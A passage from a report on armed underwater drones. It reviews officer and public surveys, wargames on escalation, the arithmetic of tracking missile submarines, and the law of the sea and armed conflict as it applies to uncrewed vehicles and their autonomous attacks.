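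A navy could make that measurement in peacetime by inserting artificial mines into sonar recordings from its own ports, as the Canadian team did, and having its own analysts review them during normal shifts, with and without the software. Mines would have to be rare, some of the software's labels would have to be wrong, and the analysts should see only what the acoustic link could deliver in time. The test would not reproduce the fear of combat, but it would measure how the navy's own analysts perform with their own equipment on local seabeds.

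## Surveys and wargames

The experiments described so far measured what people do with a machine's advice. Surveys and wargames can cover decisions that researchers cannot stage, such as whether an officer would fight alongside an armed robot or how a government would respond if an enemy destroyed one. Both methods use imagined cases, which limits what they can show about how people really behave.

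Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Officers who say they distrust a weapon may still use it, and people who have never thought about a subject will often pick an answer anyway. Surveys are more informative when researchers randomly vary the details of the case they describe. Differences between the answers then show which details matter, even if the overall level of approval is unreliable.

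Players in a wargame have to settle on a plan and may face an opponent who reacts to it, so a game can reveal options and misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss. But the designers decide how well each weapon works. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and autonomous combat vehicles. A side can win such a game because the designers gave its vehicles a high chance of hitting, so the players' choices are usually better evidence than who won.

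### Officers, cadets and experts

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an equally matched enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, which other country had it, and the casualties. The officers then rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, says that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they do not represent the US armed forces as a whole.

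The table converts his averages back to the five-point scale.

| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 3.8 |
| Lowest precision | 3.4 |
| Human and machine share control | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | 3.4 |
| International regulation | 3.7 |
| Saves the fewest of one's own soldiers | 3.3 |
| Causes the most civilian casualties | 2.9 |

Only the last figure is below the midpoint of 3, so on average the officers slightly trusted even fully autonomous systems. Their trust fell by about half a point when a system was both fully autonomous and used for strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". They trusted systems with shared control more than manually operated ones. Shared control would be hard for a navy to provide underwater, where people can often share control only before launch.

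Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but in his shorter account he presents the October 2023 survey as evidence about teams on the battlefield. The survey question fits the battlefield interpretation better, since it concerned equipment for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying messages. He argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another and invites researchers who disagree to test this.

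He also tested whether trust depends on the platform and found no clear difference between ground, air and space. None of the descriptions involved a vessel. The result is a weak reason to expect the same answers about UUVs, because radio works in all three settings but poorly underwater.

A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become US officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept mistaken targets if the system contributed a lot to the mission. The people most likely to operate future drones may therefore need more training about errors than their commanders.

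Trust is also a poor predictor of whether officers will support using a system. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reported that officers can support deploying systems they do not trust. An officer might do so because the alternative seems worse or because a superior wants the system deployed.

#### Australian cadets

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). Their survey described four levels of robot independence.

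When a human controlled every function, 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy, rising to 6 per cent when the robot could perform some pre-programmed functions by itself. At the third level, where the robot could make pre-programmed decisions about using force in a defined area, only 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing to deploy. An armed UUV that leaves port with its orders already loaded is closest to this third level.

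In Galliott and Wyatt's figures for the fourth level, full autonomy, 41.9 per cent of navy cadets, 48.2 per cent of army cadets and 50 per cent of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy. Weighted by group size, the average is about 47 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt say that a majority would refuse to deploy, but that is true only if some of the cadets who were unsure are included.

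The navy's trainees seem less opposed to full autonomy than the others, but there were only about 180 of them, so the six-point gap with the army could easily be due to chance. They were also more often unsure. The question referred to "robots" without specifying a vessel, so some of them may have pictured a machine on land.

Between 83 and 89 per cent of the cadets rated each of three possible benefits as important: less harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians. Fewer than 12 per cent said the same about less harm to enemy fighters. Among the risks, 86 per cent rated inaccurate targeting as important, 75.5 per cent the loss of human control, and 59.4 per cent unclear accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets, as future officers, already expect to be accountable for what happens under their command.

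#### A survey on training human-AI teams

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on a narrower question. Sonalysts, an American company, wanted to build a simulated task for research on human-AI teams. It invited 13 of its own employees with experience of military command to comment on the design, and 12 completed the survey.

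The 12 participants wanted tasks that force a team to process a lot of incoming data before making a complex decision. They also wanted teams made up of smaller teams, with spoken, written and face-to-face communication. Five of the 12 did not know how teams would be organised under the Pentagon's plan to link sensors across all its services, which was the model for the task.

The survey covered only twelve colleagues from one company, so it cannot represent expert opinion, and it had no question about whether human-machine teams would work in combat. The respondents' wishes would also need to change for underwater drones, because a crew that trained with plentiful data and constant communication would be poorly prepared for a drone that sends a 20-byte label and then nothing for six hours.

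### Public opinion

Surveys of the public mostly find opposition to autonomous weapons, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Galliott and Wyatt summarise several. In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned a survey of 18,795 people in many countries, and 61 per cent opposed such weapons. Of the 1,000 Australians, 59 per cent were opposed, 16 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent were unsure. The unsure share was also 25 per cent among Canadians and Americans, but about 17 per cent across all the countries. A 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics Institute found 67 per cent in favour of a ban.

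In a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, 48 per cent of American respondents opposed autonomous weapons when given no context. Opposition fell to 27 per cent when they were told that the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than remotely operated ones. The 61 per cent in the Campaign's survey is therefore best read as a reaction to the general idea, not as a prediction of how people would respond to a particular weapon in a war that their own side might lose.

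People's answers also depend on what other countries are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which 39 per cent favoured developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was believed to be developing them, and strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent.

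Lushenko's officers, by contrast, trusted the technology about equally whether China, Russia or a friendly country also had it. The two results are compatible, because a person can want a weapon built as a precaution without expecting it to work well. Lushenko's design also made an effect harder to detect. Some other country had the technology in every description, so he could compare a rival with an ally but couldn't compare either with a case where no other country had it.

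### The Hormuz wargame

In April 2026, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a conference in London that uncrewed systems could clear the Strait of Hormuz within a few weeks. Dee reported the assumptions behind this estimate, but not who played the wargame or how many times it was played.

The game had two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres. Clark assumed that a sonar scans a strip 600 metres wide, so one search of a minefield takes about 70 passes of 10 hours each. He allowed for 280 passes, enough to search both minefields twice. His suggested force included 14 medium UUVs and seven small boats towing sonar. Two littoral combat ships would control the operation, and barges would carry the drones and short-range air defences. Five more boats would tow sweep gear or carry charges to destroy mines.

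At 10 hours each, 280 passes take 2,800 hours, or about five and a half days of continuous work for the 21 vehicles with sonar. If each vehicle worked only half the time because of charging, repairs and bad weather, the search would take 11 days. "A few weeks" therefore leaves some time to identify and destroy what the sonars find.

The width of the strip affects the result more than any other assumption. According to the press reports cited earlier, the towed sonar available for the real operation scans a strip only about 30 metres wide. Clark's figure is an average across different equipment, so the two may not be directly comparable, but they differ greatly.

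| Width of each strip | Passes to search both minefields twice | Time for 21 vehicles working continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 280 | 5.6 days |
| 100 m | 1,600 | 32 days |
| 30 m | 5,300 | 106 days |

Clark also assumed that Iran would not seriously oppose the drones, which turned out to be wrong. The real clearance took about four and a half months, but this does not disprove his estimate, because the Americans worked under threat and probably with different equipment. A fairer test would be to time the same force on a range of known size, with dummy mines and no opponent. Repeating the trial while another team tried to sink the drones would show how much time opposition adds.

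### Drones and escalation

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame in which both people and machines made decisions. Players used different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

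Signalling a threat through a drone's level of autonomy would be particularly unreliable underwater. A threat works only if the other side notices it, and a submerged drone looks and sounds the same whether a human or software makes its decisions. Changing the drone's level of autonomy during a crisis would also require communicating with it.

CSIS got a different result from crisis games it designed as a randomised trial in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and that they tended to combine diplomatic, economic and other measures regardless. But CSIS tested whether people plan differently when a rival may have better AI, while the escalation in RAND's game came from machines acting faster than people could follow, so a government might be calm about a rival's technology and still lose control of a fast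 exchange.

#### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes a game that he ran several times with people who work in national security. Each team learned that an enemy had shot down a US military aircraft and had to propose a response. The scenario was the same every time, except that he chose at random whether the aircraft had a crew. He then checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers.

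Vercesi (2026) reports results from a talk he gave in Boston in *The Remote Revolution*. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, while no team that lost a drone did. "If they shot our service members, we retaliate," one player said.

Even a few teams can make such a clean split convincing. Suppose four of eight teams were naturally more aggressive, and each kind of aircraft went to four teams. The chance that all four aggressive teams would happen to get the crewed aircraft is one in 70.

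Lin-Greenberg proposes two reasons for the difference. Losing a drone is a smaller loss, so leaders feel less need to weaken the enemy or protect their country's reputation. It also causes less anger, and anger makes people more willing to take risks. He compares two real incidents from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a Russian jet. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

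The captures of underwater drones described earlier roughly fit this pattern. China kept an American glider for five days in 2016 without provoking a military response. But the game varied only who was aboard, and the drone's task may matter just as much. A government might tolerate losing a survey drone but react strongly if an enemy destroyed one that was guarding its submarines. A government may also not know for days whether an enemy destroyed its UUV or the vehicle broke down.

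#### More incidents, milder responses

*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American research organisation CNA, gives reasons to expect drones to increase escalation. Leaders may take provocative steps with drones that they would not risk with crews. Rivals may misjudge each other because there is no agreement on what an attack on an uncrewed vehicle means. CNA uses the 2016 glider as its example because the United States called the glider's capture unlawful.

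Lin-Greenberg accepts part of this argument. He says drones create a moral hazard by making confrontations easier to start, so there are more of them, though each is usually less intense. Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk depends on which effect is larger. For example, if crewed patrols cause ten incidents a year and 10 per cent of them escalate, one incident a year escalates. If drones cause 40 incidents a year and only 3 per cent escalate, an average of 1.2 incidents a year escalate. The wargames give some evidence about how often incidents escalate but none about how many incidents there would be.

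Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly. According to Breaking Defense, some require round-the-clock lookouts, which a vessel with no crew cannot have. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, proposes rules for American and Chinese drones and reports a tabletop exercise that tested them in an imagined crisis. The proposals include a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, including underwater ones, and signals to show that an operator has lost control.

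He warns that both sides might set the rules aside in a serious crisis. He also thinks rules work best when each side can check that the other is obeying them, for instance by looking at a vehicle's position, markings and visible weapons. Observers cannot see any of these on a submerged drone. Rules for UUVs would have to rely more on announcements, such as promises to avoid certain areas, and neither side could easily confirm that the other had kept its promises.

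### Could underwater drones expose missile submarines?

Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. A government that expects some of its submarines to survive a surprise attack does not have to act quickly in a crisis. If it believed that drones were following the submarines, it might feel pressure to use its missiles before losing them.

Similar worries about AI predate the current drones. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes experts at a RAND meeting who feared that faster analysis and more sensors could undermine confidence in nuclear deterrence. In RAND's report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn add that the perceived potential of such capabilities matters "whether they exist or not". These arguments concern AI and sensors in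 general, so applying them to UUVs requires estimates of how far a drone can hear, how long it can follow a submarine and how quickly it can report.

#### Finding a submarine

Suppose a submarine is somewhere in a patrol area of one million square kilometres, about twice the size of Spain. A navy could try to cover the whole area with stationary listening drones. Or it could send a smaller number to search, in which case a standard formula for random search gives the chance that at least one comes within range:

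P = 1 − e^(−Nwvt/A)

Here N is the number of drones, w is the width of water that each can monitor (twice its detection range), v is the average speed of the drones relative to the submarine, t is the search time and A is the area. With drones moving at 3 knots and a submarine at 5, v is about 10 kilometres an hour. The detection ranges in the table are illustrative because navies keep the real ones secret.

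| Detection range | Stationary drones needed to cover the area | Chance that 100 searching drones come within range in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 318,000 | 29% |
| 5 km | 12,700 | 81% |
| 20 km | 800 | Over 99% |

The last column gives people reason to worry about drones, because a hundred vehicles is a plausible number and at a range of 5 kilometres they would probably encounter the submarine within a week. Sceptics can point out that the 12,700 vehicles in the middle column would take more than 60 years to build at 200 a year, the capacity that Anduril plans for its Dive-LD.

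Detection range depends mainly on how quiet the submarine is. If sound spreads equally in all directions, a submarine that gives off a hundredth of the noise is audible at a tenth of the distance, and covering the same area takes 100 times as many stationary drones. Small vehicles are also worse at picking up low-pitched sound, which travels farthest. At 100 hertz, one wavelength in water is 15 metres. Ten hydrophones spaced half a wavelength apart, a common arrangement, form a line 67.5 metres long, while even Orca is 26 metres long. A drone could tow the line, but this would use energy and slow the drone.

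False alarms add to the difficulty. If each of 100 drones mistook a whale or a fishing boat for a submarine once a week, the navy would have to sort through 100 false reports a week to find the few real ones.

#### Keeping track of it

A single detection soon loses its value. A drone moving at 3 knots falls behind a submarine moving at 5 knots by 3.7 kilometres every hour. With a detection range of 5 kilometres, the drone would within an hour and a half lose a submarine that started beside it. If the drone's report took six hours to reach someone who could act on it, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres.

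The battery energy a drone needs to travel a given distance rises roughly with the square of its speed, so tripling the speed cuts its range to about a ninth. Anduril claims a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles for Dive-XL. If that figure applies at 3 knots, the vehicle could travel about 220 nautical miles at 9 knots. That would take about a day, while a missile submarine's patrol can last two or three months.

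The more worrying case is close to port, because submarines leave from known bases, sometimes through narrow water. Five drones with a detection range of 5 kilometres could watch a passage 50 kilometres wide, and with a range of 1 kilometre it would take 25. Successive groups of drones could then track the submarine as it moved out to sea. This would take far fewer drones than searching the open ocean, but they would have to communicate quickly and reliably. The submarine's own navy could sweep the passage for drones, escort the submarine out, or fill the water with noise.

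An attacker would need to track every submarine at sea. If it had a 90 per cent chance of tracking each of four submarines, and these chances were independent, it would track all four only 66 per cent of the time. A country with a small fleet is more exposed. Britain has four missile submarines and commits to keeping at least one at sea. When only one is out, the attacker's chance in this example is 90 per cent.

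On these figures, the sceptics have the stronger case for submarines already in the open ocean. The other side has a serious case for narrow exits and small fleets, especially if drones become much better at communicating with each other. The estimates differ mainly because people assume different detection ranges, search locations and success rates for handing over a contact.

#### Acting on a false belief

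A government could react to a threat that is not physically plausible. Drones meant for a conventional war may operate in the same water as missile submarines. In the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a study of submarine drones in a possible war over Taiwan, the US commander in the Pacific talks of turning the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Chinese leaders who found drones near a submarine base might not be able to tell whether the drones were hunting landing ships or nuclear missile submarines.

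A worried government could send more submarines to sea, move their patrols closer to home or improve its defences around ports instead of launching early. Some of these steps would make it safer to wait. Putting missiles on higher alert would be much more dangerous.

Trials could test the technical side of the dispute. A navy could have one of its own quiet submarines leave port and try to escape a group of drones. It would need to record the range of each detection, how long the drones kept contact, how many false alarms they raised and how soon an accurate position reached people ashore. If the drones repeatedly kept contact for weeks, the sceptics would have to change their minds. If they usually lost it within hours, even near port, there would be much less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough. Navies would have strong reasons to keep either result secret.

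Wargames could test the political effects of using drones to find submarines. Designers could tell some teams that drones had probably located one of their missile submarines, tell other teams nothing, and compare what the teams did with their nuclear forces. Lin-Greenberg's method would suit this well because it changes one fact and keeps the rest of the crisis the same. The results would give some idea of how dangerous it is for a government to believe that drones can find submarines, but would not show whether they can.

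## The law on attacks by underwater drones

Governments finished negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) in 1982, when warships had people aboard. The convention gives warships special rights and protections, so a commander needs to know whether an armed UUV counts as a warship before sending it to sea, but lawyers disagree on the answer.

### Warship, equipment or weapon

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* traces this definition to the 19th century, when governments wanted to distinguish warships from privateers, which were private ships licensed to attack enemy trade.

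UNCLOS does not define "ship", and definitions in other treaties vary. The main treaty on pollution from ships counts submersibles as ships, according to slides from the NUS Centre for International Law (2026) in Singapore. But Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy warn in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles* that many uncrewed craft may not count as ships and so may lack a ship's rights of navigation. The 26-metre Orca is more likely to qualify than a REMUS that two people can carry. Marking a craft's nationality is easier, since a navy can paint a flag on the hull.

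Whether a drone is under an officer's command is harder to settle. An officer ashore can give orders to a distant vehicle, and CIMSEC, a maritime security website, quotes the view that a commander need not make every decision. *From technology to law*, an academic article on sea drones, accepts remote command if a person approves the vehicle's actions or can stop them, but not if the vehicle decides alone, because software cannot hold an officer's commission. This argument seems hasty, because the officer who wrote the vehicle's orders does hold one. Admirals have also long commanded submarines that they could not reach for days, although those submarines had another officer aboard.

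The main obstacle to classifying underwater drones as warships is the crew requirement. *From technology to law* interprets Article 29 as requiring people on board, which would exclude every uncrewed vehicle, however closely someone supervises it from shore. The U.S. Navy's handbook for commanders says instead that neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be "physically on board the warship". *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, whose second edition the U.S. Naval War College published in 2025, also says that warships may be autonomous or have remote crews. The manual describes itself as restating existing law, but few other governments have taken a public position. Australia's classification manual calls such craft "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its surface drones weapons and does not appear to have registered any of them as ships.

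The wording of Article 29 supports the critics, since "manned by a crew" most naturally describes people aboard. But the article's purpose supports the American position, because the drafters wanted to limit violence at sea to disciplined forces that answer to a state, and a naval crew at a shore console meets that aim. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* reasonably calls the matter uncertain.

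A small UUV may not need its own legal status. When a submarine launches and recovers a vehicle like Razorback, a lawyer can treat the vehicle as part of the submarine's equipment, much like a ship's boat. This approach works less well for an XLUUV that leaves from a pier and has no mother ship.

A vehicle's legal status also matters before it enters service. RMIT University's *Australia’s Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* explains that Australia exempts a "defence vessel" from its civilian safety law. To qualify as a warship or similar military craft under that law, a vessel must have a military commander and a crew under military discipline. A prototype that a company tests with its own staff would therefore need a separate exemption from the civilian regulator.

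### Immunity, passage and the right to attack

| Issue | If the UUV is a warship | If it is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure by another state in peacetime | Immune | Immune only if it qualifies as government property on non-commercial service |
| Foreign territorial sea | Right of innocent passage | No right of passage |
| War at sea | May attack, stop and search ships in its own right | Its state may attack with it, as with a torpedo |
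| Destruction by another state in peacetime | May count as an armed attack, which permits self-defence | May be unlawful force, but less likely to count as an armed attack |

The 2016 glider case shows that immunity does not depend entirely on being a warship. The glider was an unarmed survey device, but the United States said that sovereign immunity protected it and that China had seized it unlawfully. UNCLOS extends immunity to government ships on non-commercial service, so the American claim depended on the glider being a ship, but it did not have to be a warship. China returned the glider without accepting that argument, so the episode did not settle the law. Immunity would not have protected the Dive-LD that Iran captured in September 2026, because Iran and the United States were in armed conflict and each could lawfully capture the other's military equipment.

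Foreign ships may cross a coastal state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, if their passage is "innocent". Article 20 requires submarines and "other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface there and show their flag, which removes most of the reason for sending a UUV. Collecting intelligence or launching a military device there also makes passage non-innocent, whatever the vehicle's status. The coastal state can tell a foreign warship to leave, but it has more freedom to act against other craft. The rule for transit through straits used for international navigation is more generous, and naval powers generally read it as allowing submarines to stay submerged. A UUV that is not a ship could not claim that right of transit.

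An armed UUV's legal status matters more for getting it to its patrol area than for the legality of the attack itself. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* repeats the traditional rule that only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy vessels and searching merchant ships for contraband. But if a UUV is a weapon, its state exercises the right and the UUV is only the means, as a torpedo would be. A navy that accepts weapon status for its armed UUVs would mainly lose the authority to stop and search ships, which a vehicle with no boarding party could hardly do anyway.

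### Two days without contact

Suppose a wartime commander releases a UUV with one torpedo, orders it to attack an enemy submarine in an area 50 kilometres square, and then loses contact with it for two days. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, examine a harder case, in which an armed vehicle waits outside an enemy harbour during a three-week mission without human contact. The scenario also includes fishing boats, a demilitarised zone and a neighbouring country that is not in the war.

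An attacker has three duties. Distinction requires the attacker to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified it, and it covers only some fighting at sea, but naval lawyers accept broadly similar rules as customary law.

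#### Whose submarine is it?

Distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones, looks fairly easy underwater because nearly all large submarines belong to navies. Tärnholm and Liwång cite Sparrow and Lucas's argument that the duty is less demanding at sea, where there are fewer possible targets and sonar can help separate military ships from civilian ones. Turner, a Canadian officer, goes further in his student paper *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels* (2021), arguing that programmers can hard-wire the legal limits so that the vehicle fires only when a target passes an acceptable threshold, unaffected by anger or pressure from colleagues.

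A threshold helps only if the vehicle can measure what makes a target lawful to attack. Sparrow and Lucas list neutral warships and surrender among the difficult cases. Russia, China, Vietnam and Algeria operate versions of the Project 636 submarine, the type that Ukraine attacked at Novorossiysk. A drone could identify the type correctly and still attack a submarine belonging to a country that is not in the war.

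Intelligence available at release can fill this gap for a while. In this example, the commander knows at release that the area contains one enemy submarine and no others. Each day there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy submarine leaves for good and a 5 per cent chance that a neutral one arrives and stays. The UUV is equally likely to meet either if it is there. In the middle column, the software recognises submarines but cannot tell whose they are. In the last column, it accepts 90 per cent of enemy submarines and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of neutral ones.

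| Time since release | Chance that an accepted target is the enemy, type unknown | Same chance with a good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 93% | 99% |
| 2 days | 83% | 98% |
| 4 days | 56% | 92% |
| 7 days | 21% | 71% |

The certainty falls mainly because the enemy submarine is likely to leave, so any submarine found later is more likely to be neutral. No treaty sets a minimum level of certainty. If the commander required 90 per cent, the order would have to lapse after about 33 hours with the weaker software and about four and a half days with the better one. The two-day silence would then be too long with the weaker software but acceptable with the better.

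#### Civilian harm and the duty to cancel

Proportionality is harder to reduce to a threshold, because it requires weighing harm against an advantage that depends on the rest of the war. Sinking a submarine on its way to fire missiles at a city may justify some risk to a nearby trawler, but it would be hard to justify any risk to sink the same submarine as it returned home damaged to surrender. The commander can make this judgment at release for the situations that seem likely, and can reduce the risk by programming the UUV to hold fire whenever it detects the sound of another vessel within the torpedo's reach. However, the UUV has no way to determine that the submarine has lost its military importance since release.

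Lawyers can also disagree about when the attack begins. On one view, it begins at release, as it does when a ship fires a long-range missile, so the commander's duties depend on what was reasonably knowable then. On another, it begins when the UUV selects a submarine, and someone should be able to verify the target at that point. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the second view attracts support because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

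The comparison with a missile, which is convincing for a flight of minutes, is weaker for a patrol of days. A commander neglected a feasible precaution if they knew that contact would probably fail and could have set a shorter patrol with little military disadvantage. So even on the first view, the order needs a time limit. On the second view, the two-day attack is probably unlawful unless the orders and sensors are sufficient for verification, because no person can cancel it.

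Before release, the commander needs evidence that the submarine is hostile, an estimate of other traffic, and test results showing what the classifier confuses. The order should lapse when any of this information becomes too old to rely on. The area limits described earlier also help keep the UUV out of neutral territorial waters, where belligerents may not fight. A state would still be responsible if its UUV broke a ceasefire before news of it reached the vehicle, and the time limits reduce that risk.

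### What the rules on mines and torpedoes add

Navies already use weapons that strike long after people have lost control of them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was adopted after the Russo-Japanese War to make the sea safer for shipping. It prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss. The convention also requires precautions for peaceful shipping in mined waters.

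The 1907 Hague Convention VIII names only mines that explode on contact, so it does not literally cover magnetic or acoustic mines. *From technology to law* describes the convention's core principles as customary law and proposes extending them to drones. An uncrewed vehicle that a person controls or oversees would have to neutralise itself within one hour of losing contact with that person, and a fully autonomous vehicle within one hour of losing contact with its headquarters.

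The proposal is a recommendation about future law. If states adopted it, the UUV in the example would be inert for 47 of its 48 silent hours. An armed UUV could barely operate beyond acoustic range, and an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link. The one-hour rule made sense for a drifting mine because the mine goes wherever the current takes it, whereas a working UUV can keep to a known area. A UUV with a dead motor is more like a drifting mine, so a duty to disarm after losing propulsion or position would follow the one-hour rule more closely and restrict military operations far less. The torpedo rule carries over directly, since a torpedo that misses a submarine and keeps searching could home in on a ferry.

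An American mine called CAPTOR, which entered service around 1979, worked much like an armed UUV lying in wait. It was a Mark 46 torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The capsule used sonar to listen for submarines, ignored surface ships by design, and released the torpedo when a target came within range. After people chose the place and the kind of target, the device selected the individual submarine, possibly months later. How reliably it could distinguish one navy's submarines from another's is not public.

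The CAPTOR mine weakens the claim that a weapon that selects its own target underwater is legally new. But it gives little support for the legality of armed UUVs, because a mine stays where its owners put it, so they can warn neutral ships of a danger zone and later sweep the mine. The owners of a UUV can also declare a danger zone, but they have to trust the vehicle to stay inside it.

Directive 3000.09, which sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, excludes mines. It therefore would not cover a moored capsule with a torpedo, but, oddly, it could cover a UUV that carried the same torpedo, settled on the seabed and waited.

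### Searching for the shipwrecked

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" without delay after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. A UUV has no one to pull survivors out of the water and nowhere to put them. Crewed submarines have a similar problem, since they have little spare room and may be sunk if they surface. The Convention allows for this by requiring only measures that are "possible".

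The duty rests on the state, however, which can do more than the vehicle alone. A UUV could surface after an attack and send its position by satellite, or release a buoy that does so later. The enemy will already know from the explosion that something is there, so stealth is a weaker excuse for not reporting than it was before the attack. If the UUV in the example reported only when contact resumed two days later, anyone in cold water would probably have died by then. A navy that could have fitted a buoy but did not would struggle to argue that it had taken all possible measures.

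People who have abandoned ship and crews who surrender are also protected from attack. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology cannot understand contextual signals as a human can, which creates a high risk of misidentifying a target. She was describing soldiers, but the same difficulty arises when a damaged submarine surfaces so that its crew can escape. An order never to fire twice at the same submarine would reduce the risk but sometimes let a damaged enemy get away.

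A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare gives merchant ships further protection. It forbids sinking one before its passengers and crew are in a place of safety, unless the ship resists or persistently refuses to stop. An uncrewed vehicle cannot move people to safety alone, so its orders should rule out attacks on merchant ships, except those that have lost their protection, for example by carrying out military tasks.

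### Policies and the treaty talks

#### The United States

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area that their commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. An armed UUV with a firm time limit could satisfy this wording even if nobody could contact it for two days.

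The presidential memorandum ordering an update of the directive came out in early June 2026, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report republished by Argentina's Formosa Deportiva. Its 90-day deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a revised directive by December. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Meanwhile, a Pentagon memo reported on 2 December set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

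New targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish, suggests a move toward greater autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though these raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future. Monitoring is the form of human control that a submerged UUV is least able to support.

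#### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and how widely a weapon may operate, and on the situations in which armed forces use it. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

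A UUV that hunts submarines would meet some of these limits fairly well. Its target is a military object by nature, and few civilians may be present in the open sea. It would fail the supervision requirement whenever it lost contact, so a treaty that applied this requirement strictly would rule out the two-day mission. The prohibition on targeting people is less likely to apply because the UUV looks for a vessel, even though an attack may kill everyone inside.

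#### States that want a treaty and states that don't

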